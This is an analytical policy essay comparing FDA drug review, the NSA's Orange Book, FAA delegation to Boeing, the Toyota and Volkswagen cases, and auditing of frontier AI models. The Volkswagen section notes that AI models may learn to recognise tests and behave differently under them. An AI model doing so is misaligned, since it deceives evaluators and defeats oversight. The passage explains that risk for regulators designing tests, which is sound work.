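Most of the improvement came within three years of the law, but the fees do not explain all of it, because approval times had already been falling by about 1.7% a year. Using data on 662 approvals, Berndt and colleagues estimated that if that trend had continued without the law, the typical approval time would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. It fell to 14.2, so they attribute about two thirds of the reduction to the law, most of it in the first five years.

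Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) looked at 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding mattered much more than its source. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) adds that federal funding had been rapidly expanding review staff for about five years before the law. The researchers attributed the faster approvals to this long rise in staffing rather than to any particular feature of the law.

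The 3.3-month figure can't hold over the whole expansion, since a thousand extra reviewers would then have cut 33 months from a process that took 27. But the two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the fees mainly paid for more reviewers. Both are consistent with the FDA getting faster because it had more people. A government that didn't want to take industry money could probably have paid for much of the same improvement with taxes.

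The deadlines also measured how quickly the FDA answered applications, while patients cared about how quickly drugs were approved. The FDA could meet its target by sending a letter listing problems the company still had to fix. Under the original law, the target for standard drugs was an answer within 12 months, but the FDA approved only 14% of them in that time. The share of standard applications approved in the first round of review fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. Over the same period, the FDA kept answering on time, but approval times for standard drugs with a completely new active ingredient rose from 13 months to 20.

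### What the growth cost

The FDA as a whole did not grow. It had 9,013 full-time posts in 1992 and 8,917 in 2000. Drug review gained almost as many posts as the FDA's other work lost, which was more than 1,100 across areas including food safety, medical devices and factory inspections. The spending floor contributed to these losses. Officials could not tell exactly how much they had spent on reviews until the year was over, so they overspent to be safe, by 3–10% in most years and by 23% in 1996. Congress also failed to fund about $250 million of pay rises over eight years, and the FDA took much of that money from staff outside drug review.

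The FDA also had trouble keeping reviewers. GAO compared the yearly rate at which specialists left the agency with the rates at two other federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

| Occupation, 1998–2000 | FDA | CDC | NIH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical officers | 10.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Mathematical statisticians | 14.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
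| Pharmacologists | 9.6% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Chemists | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.4% |

The FDA told GAO that experienced reviewers could earn more in the drug industry, which wanted people who knew how reviews worked. It raised the pay of about 250 of them with retention allowances of up to 10%. Workload probably contributed too. After 1997 the FDA had to hold more meetings with companies during drug development, and a full meeting could take its staff 125 to 545 hours in total, mostly in preparation.

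Training suffered as a result, so more posts did not automatically mean more skill. The FDA recommended about 20 days of training a year, but reviewers of biologics (medicines such as vaccines and gene therapies) averaged 12. In a survey of drug and biotechnology companies, 27% said that reviewers' lack of expertise slowed approvals, up from 17% in 1995. The companies had an interest in blaming reviewers, but their complaint is plausible given the turnover and the missed training.

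### The dispute over safety

Critics suspected that faster reviews let through more unsafe drugs, but GAO's figures show how hard this is to prove. Companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, six of the 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the fee law took effect and nine of the 259 approved in the next eight years. At the old rate, they would have withdrawn eight of the 259, so the difference is one drug. Comparing four-year periods makes the increase look much larger, from 1.6% to 5.3%, but the FDA objected, seemingly rightly, that such small numbers prove little.

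In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14% of the first group later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the rest. The FDA found errors in the data. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings but said the FDA's records also omitted some. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one.

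The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered more years and has two parts, which are not equally convincing. The first shows that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadline. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak in approvals also moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, which is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

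The second part links approval just before a deadline to 3.3 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study suggests that officials under time pressure may have cut short the final discussions about labels and risks.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant effect. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had an interest in the dispute, but the statistical objection is serious. Drugs with unusual risks may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Withdrawals are also so rare that a few misclassified drugs could change the result.

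There is strong evidence that deadlines bunched decisions together, but whether this hurt patients is disputed. Even Carpenter, who argued that it did, said in 2008 that nobody could point to a particular drug and show that two more months would have made the difference. The terms the FDA proposed in August 2026 for the next five years include a discretionary one-time extension of a review deadline, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That could reduce the pressure to decide quickly.

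### Dependence on the companies

Industry fees paid for 7% of drug review in 1993 and half of it by 2001. In 2025 they made up more than 70% of the FDA's whole budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026). Every five years the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money. The FDA also holds meetings for patients and the public, but these mostly consist of presentations by its own staff. In the most recent completed round, 45 of the 54 participants the study examined had ties to the drug industry.

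The companies closely follow how the FDA spends the fees they pay. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in early 2026 their negotiators questioned why fee-funded payroll spending had risen in a year when the agency cut staff. The question was reasonable, but few regulators have to explain their payroll to the companies they regulate.

*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, a study of American and European drug regulation, cites earlier work arguing that the repeated negotiations increased industry influence and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical evidence. Carpenter and colleagues found that the source of money hardly affected review times, but this only partly answers the concern, because an agency could spend the same time on each review and still lower its standards.

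The rules on how the FDA could spend the fees offer clearer evidence of influence. For the first ten years, the agency could use fee money to approve drugs but not for additional safety monitoring after approval. In 2002 Congress renewed the law and let the agency spend about $71 million over five years on that monitoring, enough for 100 new staff. The earlier restriction mattered even without pressure on individual reviewers. Under it, the FDA had gained a thousand people for drug approval, which the companies wanted done faster, but could not use fees to expand safety monitoring, which could take products off the market.

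### The Orange Book

The computer security programme arose because military users in the late 1960s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but no available system could reliably keep secrets from those without clearance. Lipner (2015), who worked on both the early research and the criteria, tells the history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. A Pentagon task force studied the problem from 1967 to 1969, and a panel in 1972 estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

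The military first paid contractors to develop secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria that ordinary computer companies could meet with their own products. It opened a Computer Security Center inside the NSA in 1981 and published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. The centre had considerable expertise from the start, including that of veterans of the Air Force's research and specialists at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that had been drafting criteria since 1979.

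The criteria sorted products into classes. In the C classes, users decided who could read their files. From B1 upwards, the system also had to enforce "mandatory" controls, which stop secret information from reaching someone without clearance even if a user wants to share it. Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations in 15 years, including some of successive versions of the same product.

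| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Users control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with stricter access controls and records of use | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | Mandatory controls with an increasingly rigorous design | 11 |
| A1 | A formally verified design | 4 |

### How an evaluation went

A company chose a class, adapted its product and prepared a user's guide, an administrator's manual, test records and a design description. A team of government staff and contractors then examined the product and decided whether it met each requirement. If it passed, it went on a public list of evaluated products.

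The first results surprised the companies. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframe computers, as an example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in the lower C1 class. Discussions at the time were about whether a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the system too much, but a competing product did prevent it and got the higher rating.

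Later disagreements were less clear-cut, because the people who applied the criteria had mostly not written them. The criteria required controls on "named objects", such as files and programs. The authors presumably knew what they meant, but the evaluators had to decide whether the term included the channels programs use to send each other messages. In 1985 the centre set up an online forum to settle such questions, and it collected over 2,500 entries. In a 1988 entry, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant, which companies had reason to find frustrating.

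The evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even for the lower classes, because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Many companies did not have complete or current documents, so they hired people to write them, and their own programmers never used the results. The requirement made each evaluation slower and more expensive without making the product any safer.

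### Why certified products were often out of date

The centre completed 20 evaluations between 1984 and 1990, fewer than three a year. Each rating applied to one version of a product, and software companies kept releasing new versions while they waited. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 and received a C2 rating for it in July 1995, two months after replacing it with version 3.51. The rating covered only a computer without a network connection. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 replaced it.

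The criteria also became outdated. Schaefer, one of the contributors, confirms in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were meant for standalone computers. By the 1990s most offices had connected their machines to networks. According to an article circulated by Information Security News in 2001, this change had doomed the Orange Book. In the terms used for AI evaluation, the release lag for each product was a problem, but the test lag was worse because it affected all of them.

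The highest classes had deeper problems. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a usable system needed some "trusted" programs that could break the rules, and designers could not in practice eliminate every covert channel, a hidden way for programs to pass information to each other. Lipner reports that in one Navy experiment, a secure message system built on the official model was almost unusable.

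Few customers wanted these products anyway. Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few people would buy it. By then the government had already settled for a lower standard. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use systems rated C2, a level that most ordinary operating systems could reach with modest changes. The centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies eventually responded, and the centre completed 17 evaluations in 1994, compared with 6 in 1992. But because C2 required so little change, the policy mainly increased the number of certificates.

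Lipner still credits the programme with making companies pay more attention to security. The access controls required for C2 are now common, though companies might well have added them anyway. Lipner also says the criteria led researchers to spend years on features that hardly anyone used.

### The move to commercial laboratories

The centre accepted only American companies, so other governments set up their own schemes. Several European countries agreed on shared criteria, so an American company often had to have the same product evaluated twice. In the early 1990s the two sides began to negotiate a single set of rules, the Common Criteria, which had replaced both systems by the end of the decade. According to Lipner, 17 countries were carrying out such evaluations by 2015 and nine more accepted the results.

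The new system also shifted more of the evaluation work to commercial laboratories, which Britain already licensed and the NSA began to approve in the late 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, a company pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a government body checks the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A government therefore no longer needs enough evaluators for every product, and a company does not have to wait for a government team, but the company is also the laboratory's customer.

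Commercial laboratories did not solve the main problem. The first Common Criteria evaluations still required extensive design documents and frequent rulings on what the rules meant. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to find and publish security flaws in commercial software, and certified products turned out to be no harder to attack than others. The Orange Book had centered on broad evaluations of operating systems. In 2014, about 30 years later, the US government's scheme concluded that these were not worth their cost, and it now limits evaluations to tests of specific security features.

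### How frontier AI compares

| | Medicines after 1992 | Computer security after 1983 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of change | A drug stays the same for decades | New versions often within a year or two | New models within months |
| Power to hold back sale | No sale without approval | None, but some government buyers required a rating | None for AISI or its American counterpart, while the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model |
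| Source of money | Company fees and taxes | Taxes for the evaluators, with companies paying to prepare | Mostly taxes |
| What the public body judged | Trial data from the company | Documents and the product | Its own tests and whatever the developer shares |
| Workload | 101–134 new applications a year, 1998–2001 | About five evaluations a year | About 15 systems a year at AISI |

The FDA could grow slowly because its task was fairly stable. The number of new applications hardly changed in the late 1990s, and a drug did not change while it waited 14 months for approval. If AISI's cyber time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about eightfold in 14 months. A public AI body that hired and reviewed at the FDA's pace would be judging models that their developers had already replaced.

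Premarket approval also explains why the drug companies agreed to pay. They lost sales when the FDA was short of reviewers, so a $100,000 fee for a faster answer was a good deal. AI developers can release their models even if AISI is short of testers, and the free help they get from those testers is a much weaker reason to fund hundreds of posts. Washington's informal control over releases in 2026 may have given American developers a stronger reason, at least while it lasts.

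Fees would also make an AI evaluator more dependent on the companies it tests than the FDA is. Many companies pay the FDA, so it can refuse one company's drug without putting its budget at risk. Most of an AI evaluator's fees would come from a handful of developers. A legislature could reduce their influence by setting the amount of the fees in law for more than five years, and by letting the evaluator spend the money on any part of its work from the start.

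The FDA could also hire doctors, chemists and statisticians, who train at universities and work in many places besides drug companies, including the CDC and the NIH. But so few people know how to evaluate a frontier model that a public body could not find a thousand of them even with the money. It may still be able to use more people from established professions, such as statisticians and security engineers, to judge the evidence that developers submit.

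Frontier AI has more in common with the Orange Book on speed and power over sales, but the evaluation work differs in an encouraging way. The NSA's evaluators tried to establish from documents and design reviews that a system was secure, while AISI can run an automated attack test on a new model and publish a result within days. That speed applies to measurement, but judging a safety case involves reading a company's documents and arguing about what its claims mean, as the Orange Book evaluators did, and AI has no settled criteria for it either. An AI regulator that asked for a full safety case on every new version could easily end up with the same backlog.

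A government could also use its power as a customer by buying only AI models that a public body had tested. "C2 by '92" suggests that companies would respond to such a rule, provided the standard was close to what they already sold. It also suggests that the standard should be chosen carefully, because agencies kept requiring a rating for years before anyone checked whether rated products resisted real attacks better than unrated ones. An AI testing body could routinely make that check by comparing its verdict on each model with what attackers later managed to do with the model.

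## When regulators relied on others' testing: aircraft, cars and AI auditors

The FDA and the NSA both used their own staff to judge each product. Many regulators instead delegate most of that work. They set the standard, let a manufacturer or an outside laboratory run the tests, and keep enough skilled staff to check the results. Delegation requires far fewer public employees, which makes it attractive in a field as short of experts as AI. But those employees have to recognise poor testing, and they can lose that skill if they rarely test anything themselves.

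### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner before it can carry passengers, and for more than 50 years it has let people outside the agency do part of the work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, explains how that arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, often employees of the manufacturer, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme for delegating to whole companies, which was fully in place four years later. Boeing could then appoint and manage its own representatives with little involvement from the FAA. Boeing also paid these representatives, although they acted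 for the government.

Delegation has advantages. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than a visiting inspector could, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. The FAA intended to delegate certification of designs that were low-risk and well understood, and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In practice it delegated much more, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

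In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The delegated tasks included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA had originally kept responsibility for those documents.

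MCAS acted on readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots eventually lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

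The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned, found that the agency's staff had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. With the full details, they would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work.

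The reviewers thought the FAA's engineers might have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved. The main danger of delegation for any regulator is that a shortage of staff leads it to delegate more, which gives its remaining staff less practice. The transport department's inspector general had already found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on its delegates often turned up minor issues such as paperwork errors, which are much easier to find than a flaw in a flight-control system.

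Boeing's representatives knew more than the FAA did, but their knowledge did not reliably reach the agency. The programme placed Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that those experts would have fewer questions to answer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which representatives did not pass on important safety information to the FAA because no rule required it, even though some had raised the problem inside Boeing. In a company survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure".

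More experts at the FAA would not have solved everything, though. Senior managers there overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour at least twice, over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the 787.

### The safety record and the 2020 law

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in over 90 million flights.

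After the crashes, the transport secretary also appointed an independent panel of aviation and safety experts, which published the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). According to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*, the panel made 29 recommendations but called delegation "appropriate and effective". Senator Maria Cantwell disagreed the next day in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cantwell to Chao* (2020). She accepted some of the recommendations but thought the report fell short.

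The record is good evidence that a country can delegate a lot and still have very safe flights. It is weaker evidence for delegating to whole companies, because the FAA's programme for doing so was fully in place only from about 2009, and deaths had already been falling for years. Better pilot training and maintenance probably contributed too. The figure of one death also excludes both MAX crashes, because it covers only American airlines and both aircraft belonged to foreign ones. On the other hand, the House investigation looked only at Boeing, so its findings may not apply to other manufacturers.

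Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee dates to 27 December 2020. The FAA must approve each representative whom a company like Boeing selects, and it can fine managers who interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

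Two months later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing's set-up still did not ensure that its representatives were independent. The audit mostly took place before the law passed, so it is weak evidence of whether the law worked. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to an existing aircraft, which is how Boeing added MCAS to the 737. AI regulators will face the problem of new technology in existing products far more often, because developers release new versions of their models every few months.

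### Toyota and the borrowed engineers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States, and much of its work is investigating defects in cars already on the road. Over about a decade, it received some 3,000 complaints of Toyotas accelerating on their own. The Associated Press's *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011) reports that the complaints alleged 93 deaths, of which NHTSA confirmed five.

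In February 2010, members of Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) whether faulty electronics or software could be causing unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. A month later, the agency enlisted NASA engineers, including experts in how electronic devices interfere with each other, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Presumably NHTSA did not have enough specialists for an investigation of that size.

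NHTSA had borrowed expertise before. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* describes how NHTSA investigated the Audi 5000 in the 1980s, when owners reported unintended acceleration at a rate of 556 per 100,000 vehicles, compared with an average of 28 for all cars. The agency turned to the Transportation Systems Center, a research centre in its own department, which concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal.

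The same centre then studied ten makes of car. It tested cruise-control units for months under changing temperature, power supply and electrical interference, and published its conclusions in 1989. Those test results stopped being relevant as car designs changed during the 1990s, but NHTSA's investigators were still using the report's description of pedal mistakes to sort complaints when the Toyota ones arrived. The description may well have remained accurate, but an agency with its own electronics team could have checked it more regularly.

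About 30 NASA engineers spent ten months studying Toyota's electronic throttle control, according to *NASA's Toyota Study* (2011), a copy of the official announcement. They looked for design weaknesses that could make a car accelerate by itself and reviewed drivers' complaints. In February 2011 they reported no evidence that an electronic fault had caused large unintended accelerations.

The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and said that there was no electronic cause, "Period", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA team, said only that an electronic cause was unlikely and that the study could not rule it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds* quotes the report's warning that a lack of proof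 "does not vindicate the system".

AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a model fails a test. A regulator that borrows experts still needs a permanent employee who can stop a minister from claiming more than the experts found.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that examined both agencies' reports, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

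The ten-month wait was acceptable in the Toyota case because the cars were already on the road and did not change. A frontier model could be out of date by then. Regulators can still borrow expertise for AI if the arrangement is in place before they need it. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as AI assessors nearly meet this condition, because they already have contracts with the defence department. Their staff know cybersecurity well, but probably only some have experience drawing out a frontier model's full capabilities.

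### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates car emissions, was much better equipped than NHTSA. It had its own laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It could also recruit capable engineers, and few of them left, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Manufacturers tested their own cars and submitted the results, and the EPA repeated some of the tests before approving a model for sale.

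The main test puts a car on rollers and takes it through a fixed pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds, about half an hour. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official tests and turned the emission control system fully on during them, but turned much of it off in normal driving. A car could therefore pass every time in Ann Arbor and still emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

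In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an independent research group, paid West Virginia University $70,000 to study diesel cars in real traffic, expecting to show that they were clean. WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) reports that the university's five-person team could not find diesel cars to rent in the east, so it went to California, where it obtained three. Graduate students took turns driving them in 16-hour shifts, and one trip covered nearly 4,000 kilometres.

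| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, relative to the limit | In the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15–35 times | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5–20 times | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below it, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

These results are from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* The laboratory tests mattered as much as the road tests, because they showed that the Volkswagens' controls could work. Without them, poor technology might have explained the high emissions on the road.

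The study's budget understates its true cost. The portable measuring equipment cost $250,000, over three times the budget for the whole project, so the university could afford the work only because it already had the equipment and people who knew how to use it. It had both because of an earlier case. In the late 1990s, regulators found that six makers of truck engines were using software that changed how the engines ran during tests. The makers' settlement with the EPA cost them $1 billion and required them to pay for research on real-world pollution. West Virginia's engineers helped develop the portable equipment for that research. The EPA had therefore helped create the outside team that later found what its own tests had missed.

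ICCT's study showing the discrepancy came out in May 2014, and a Volkswagen recall late that year made little difference. Claims Journal (2015) reports that the company admitted to the software only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, about 16 months after the study and some seven years after the first of these cars went on sale. By then Volkswagen had sold most of the roughly 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

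The EPA gave its inspector general several reasons for missing the fraud, including that diesels made up a tiny share of American cars and that Volkswagen had kept the software out of its applications. But the agency had relied entirely on the standard tests, even though it had dealt with devices that defeat emission controls since 1973 and had caught Volkswagen with undisclosed ones in 1974. Dan Carder, who led the university's centre, compared relying on the standard tests to giving students the questions before an exam.

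The remedy was comparatively simple. Within a week of the notice, the EPA told manufacturers to expect unfamiliar tests. It began varying the standard test and measuring cars on the road. Within 16 months of the notice, it had accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device too.

AI models can also recognise tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, but a model may learn to do it without anyone intending it. The EPA's remedy should still help an AI regulator, because a developer or model cannot easily prepare for a test it has never seen. An outside team can supply some of those tests, but it can run them on an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, whereas West Virginia's engineers could rent a Jetta without asking Volkswagen.

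The case is also a weak argument for leaving testing to outsiders. The team was not looking for fraud, and Carder thought the outcome might have been different if it had found cars closer to home. Its findings would have mattered little to Volkswagen if the EPA and California could not have refused approval.

### The turn to outside AI evaluators

Frontier AI already has a small industry of outside evaluators. AISI has worked with the security companies Irregular and SpecterOps, and the American centre had Scale AI build a benchmark. METR goes further than most by examining what happens inside companies, as it did at Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.2. It needs the developer's agreement to do this, so a developer that dislikes its findings could decline the next examination.

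Governments are also turning to auditors. An evaluator measures what a model does, while an auditor checks whether a company has followed a law, a standard or its own promises. An audit may include new tests of the model, or it may consist only of reading documents and interviewing staff.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them for four of its main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December, each company has to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor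 to do the same. A company faces no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The NSA's evaluators had published criteria and still spent years arguing over what individual requirements meant. An auditor with no such criteria may end up checking a company against the company's own rules.

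No one has to approve the auditors either. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the accord's treatment of independent assessments a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, an accredited firm that sells such services, and would benefit from a rule that shut out unaccredited competitors. The question is still reasonable, because at present almost anyone with a contract could be called an auditor.

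Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. A law it passed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This gives auditors more than a year to prepare, but yearly audits are infrequent compared with how fast models improve. At METR's latest rate for software, time horizons would grow tenfold in 12 months. Many of the audited models will be out of date by the time the auditor finishes.

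A yearly audit makes more sense as a check on the company's process. An auditor can check whether the developer tested every model before using it, whether the tests were hard enough and whether managers acted on bad results. The answers would remain useful after the models had changed. The FAA's experience suggests that regulators should monitor what auditors find, because if they report only missing signatures, the company may be safe or the auditors may be unable to judge anything more difficult.

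### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the company it audits can lose the contract for being too strict. The commercial laboratories that took over computer security evaluations had the same weakness. An outside firm should be more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because its staff do not depend on the developer for promotion. But there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could cost a specialist firm much of its income.

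The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse to break this link. Auditors would have to meet minimum standards to get accreditation, and the government would oversee them directly. Developers would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which would use the money to fund auditors, including new firms. The clearinghouse would also assign an auditor to each developer, so developers could not pick a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

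The proposal is modeled partly on financial auditing. Accountants who audit American public companies answer to an independent board that the government oversees. The clearinghouse would go further, since public companies normally still choose their own accountants.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who can act on a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's representatives before the 2020 law | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, by refusing approval |
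| NASA's study of Toyota | NHTSA | The government | NHTSA, by seeking a recall |
| West Virginia's road tests | ICCT | ICCT | The EPA and California, by refusing approval |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody under the accord itself |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Depends on the law Congress passes |

Joining the clearinghouse and paying its fees would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. A state could close this gap by accepting audits only from accredited firms. Illinois would be an obvious place to start, since its developers will need an auditor anyway.

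Political control is a harder problem. The federation wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay independent of the president. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and whoever controlled it could assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. The White House's involvement in CAISI during 2026 makes that a realistic worry. Assigning qualified firms at random would leave less room for favours, but some auditors would then have to learn an unfamiliar company's systems from scratch.

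### Will auditors add skilled people?

Delegation let the FAA use about 1,500 Boeing employees without hiring them. The closest equivalent in AI would be to let the evaluation teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind act for the government. This would add more expertise than any other option, but it would recreate Boeing's conflict of interest.

Outside auditors are more independent, but they also need skilled staff. If each of the six companies in the accord needed ten auditors who can run a frontier evaluation, that would be 60 people, equivalent to more than half of AISI's technical staff and well above the 36 in the AI Office unit that evaluates models. Many would have to come from those bodies, from METR or from the developers. Audit firms can also pay more than governments, so the accord could leave public bodies with fewer evaluators than they have now.

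Much audit work needs more common skills than evaluating frontier models does. A security assessor with no experience of frontier models can check who has access to a model's weights, whether staff followed the company's release procedure and whether the board received incident reports. Established assessment firms already employ such people, so audits could quickly improve the checking of company controls. At least at first, audits will do far less to help anyone judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was hard enough.

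New evaluators can learn on the job, but it takes time. Three of the five people who worked on the Volkswagen study were graduate students, at a centre that had worked on emissions for decades and had more than 30 graduate students by 2016. One of the three later went to work for General Motors. Universities could train AI evaluators the same way, and some of them would presumably also go to work for AI companies.

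A regulator that relies on auditors therefore still needs its own testers, though fewer than if it did all the testing itself. Repeating some of the auditors' tests, as the EPA does with manufacturers' tests, is a cheap way to keep those testers in practice, provided the regulator also changes the tests. Running AISI's whole cyber suite on one model costs little enough that a public body could do it for a random sample of audited models and compare its scores with the auditor's.

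## Must public evaluation always lag?

A public body with good auditors, plenty of money and full legal powers would still learn about a new model later than the company that trained it. A constant delay is much easier to tolerate than one that grows every year, but people who argue that the lag is permanent usually do not clearly distinguish the two.

### The argument for a permanent lag

The argument has four premises:

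1. Developers see their own models first.
2. Developers pay evaluators more than governments do.
3. Developers have not written down some of what they know about testing their models.
4. Public budgets move yearly, while model capability doubles within months.

A developer sees its model first and keeps that head start until it shares the model. The length of the delay is mostly the developer's choice. AISI had Claude Mythos Preview almost from the start but waited at least five weeks for Mythos 5.1. The delay would grow only if companies withheld their models for longer.

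Higher pay at AI companies leaves public bodies with smaller or less experienced teams, but it does not push them further behind each year unless the pay gap also grows. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), but they see its dependence on the companies' goodwill as the bigger threat. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could widen the pay gap or make some of its staff rich enough to accept a government salary.

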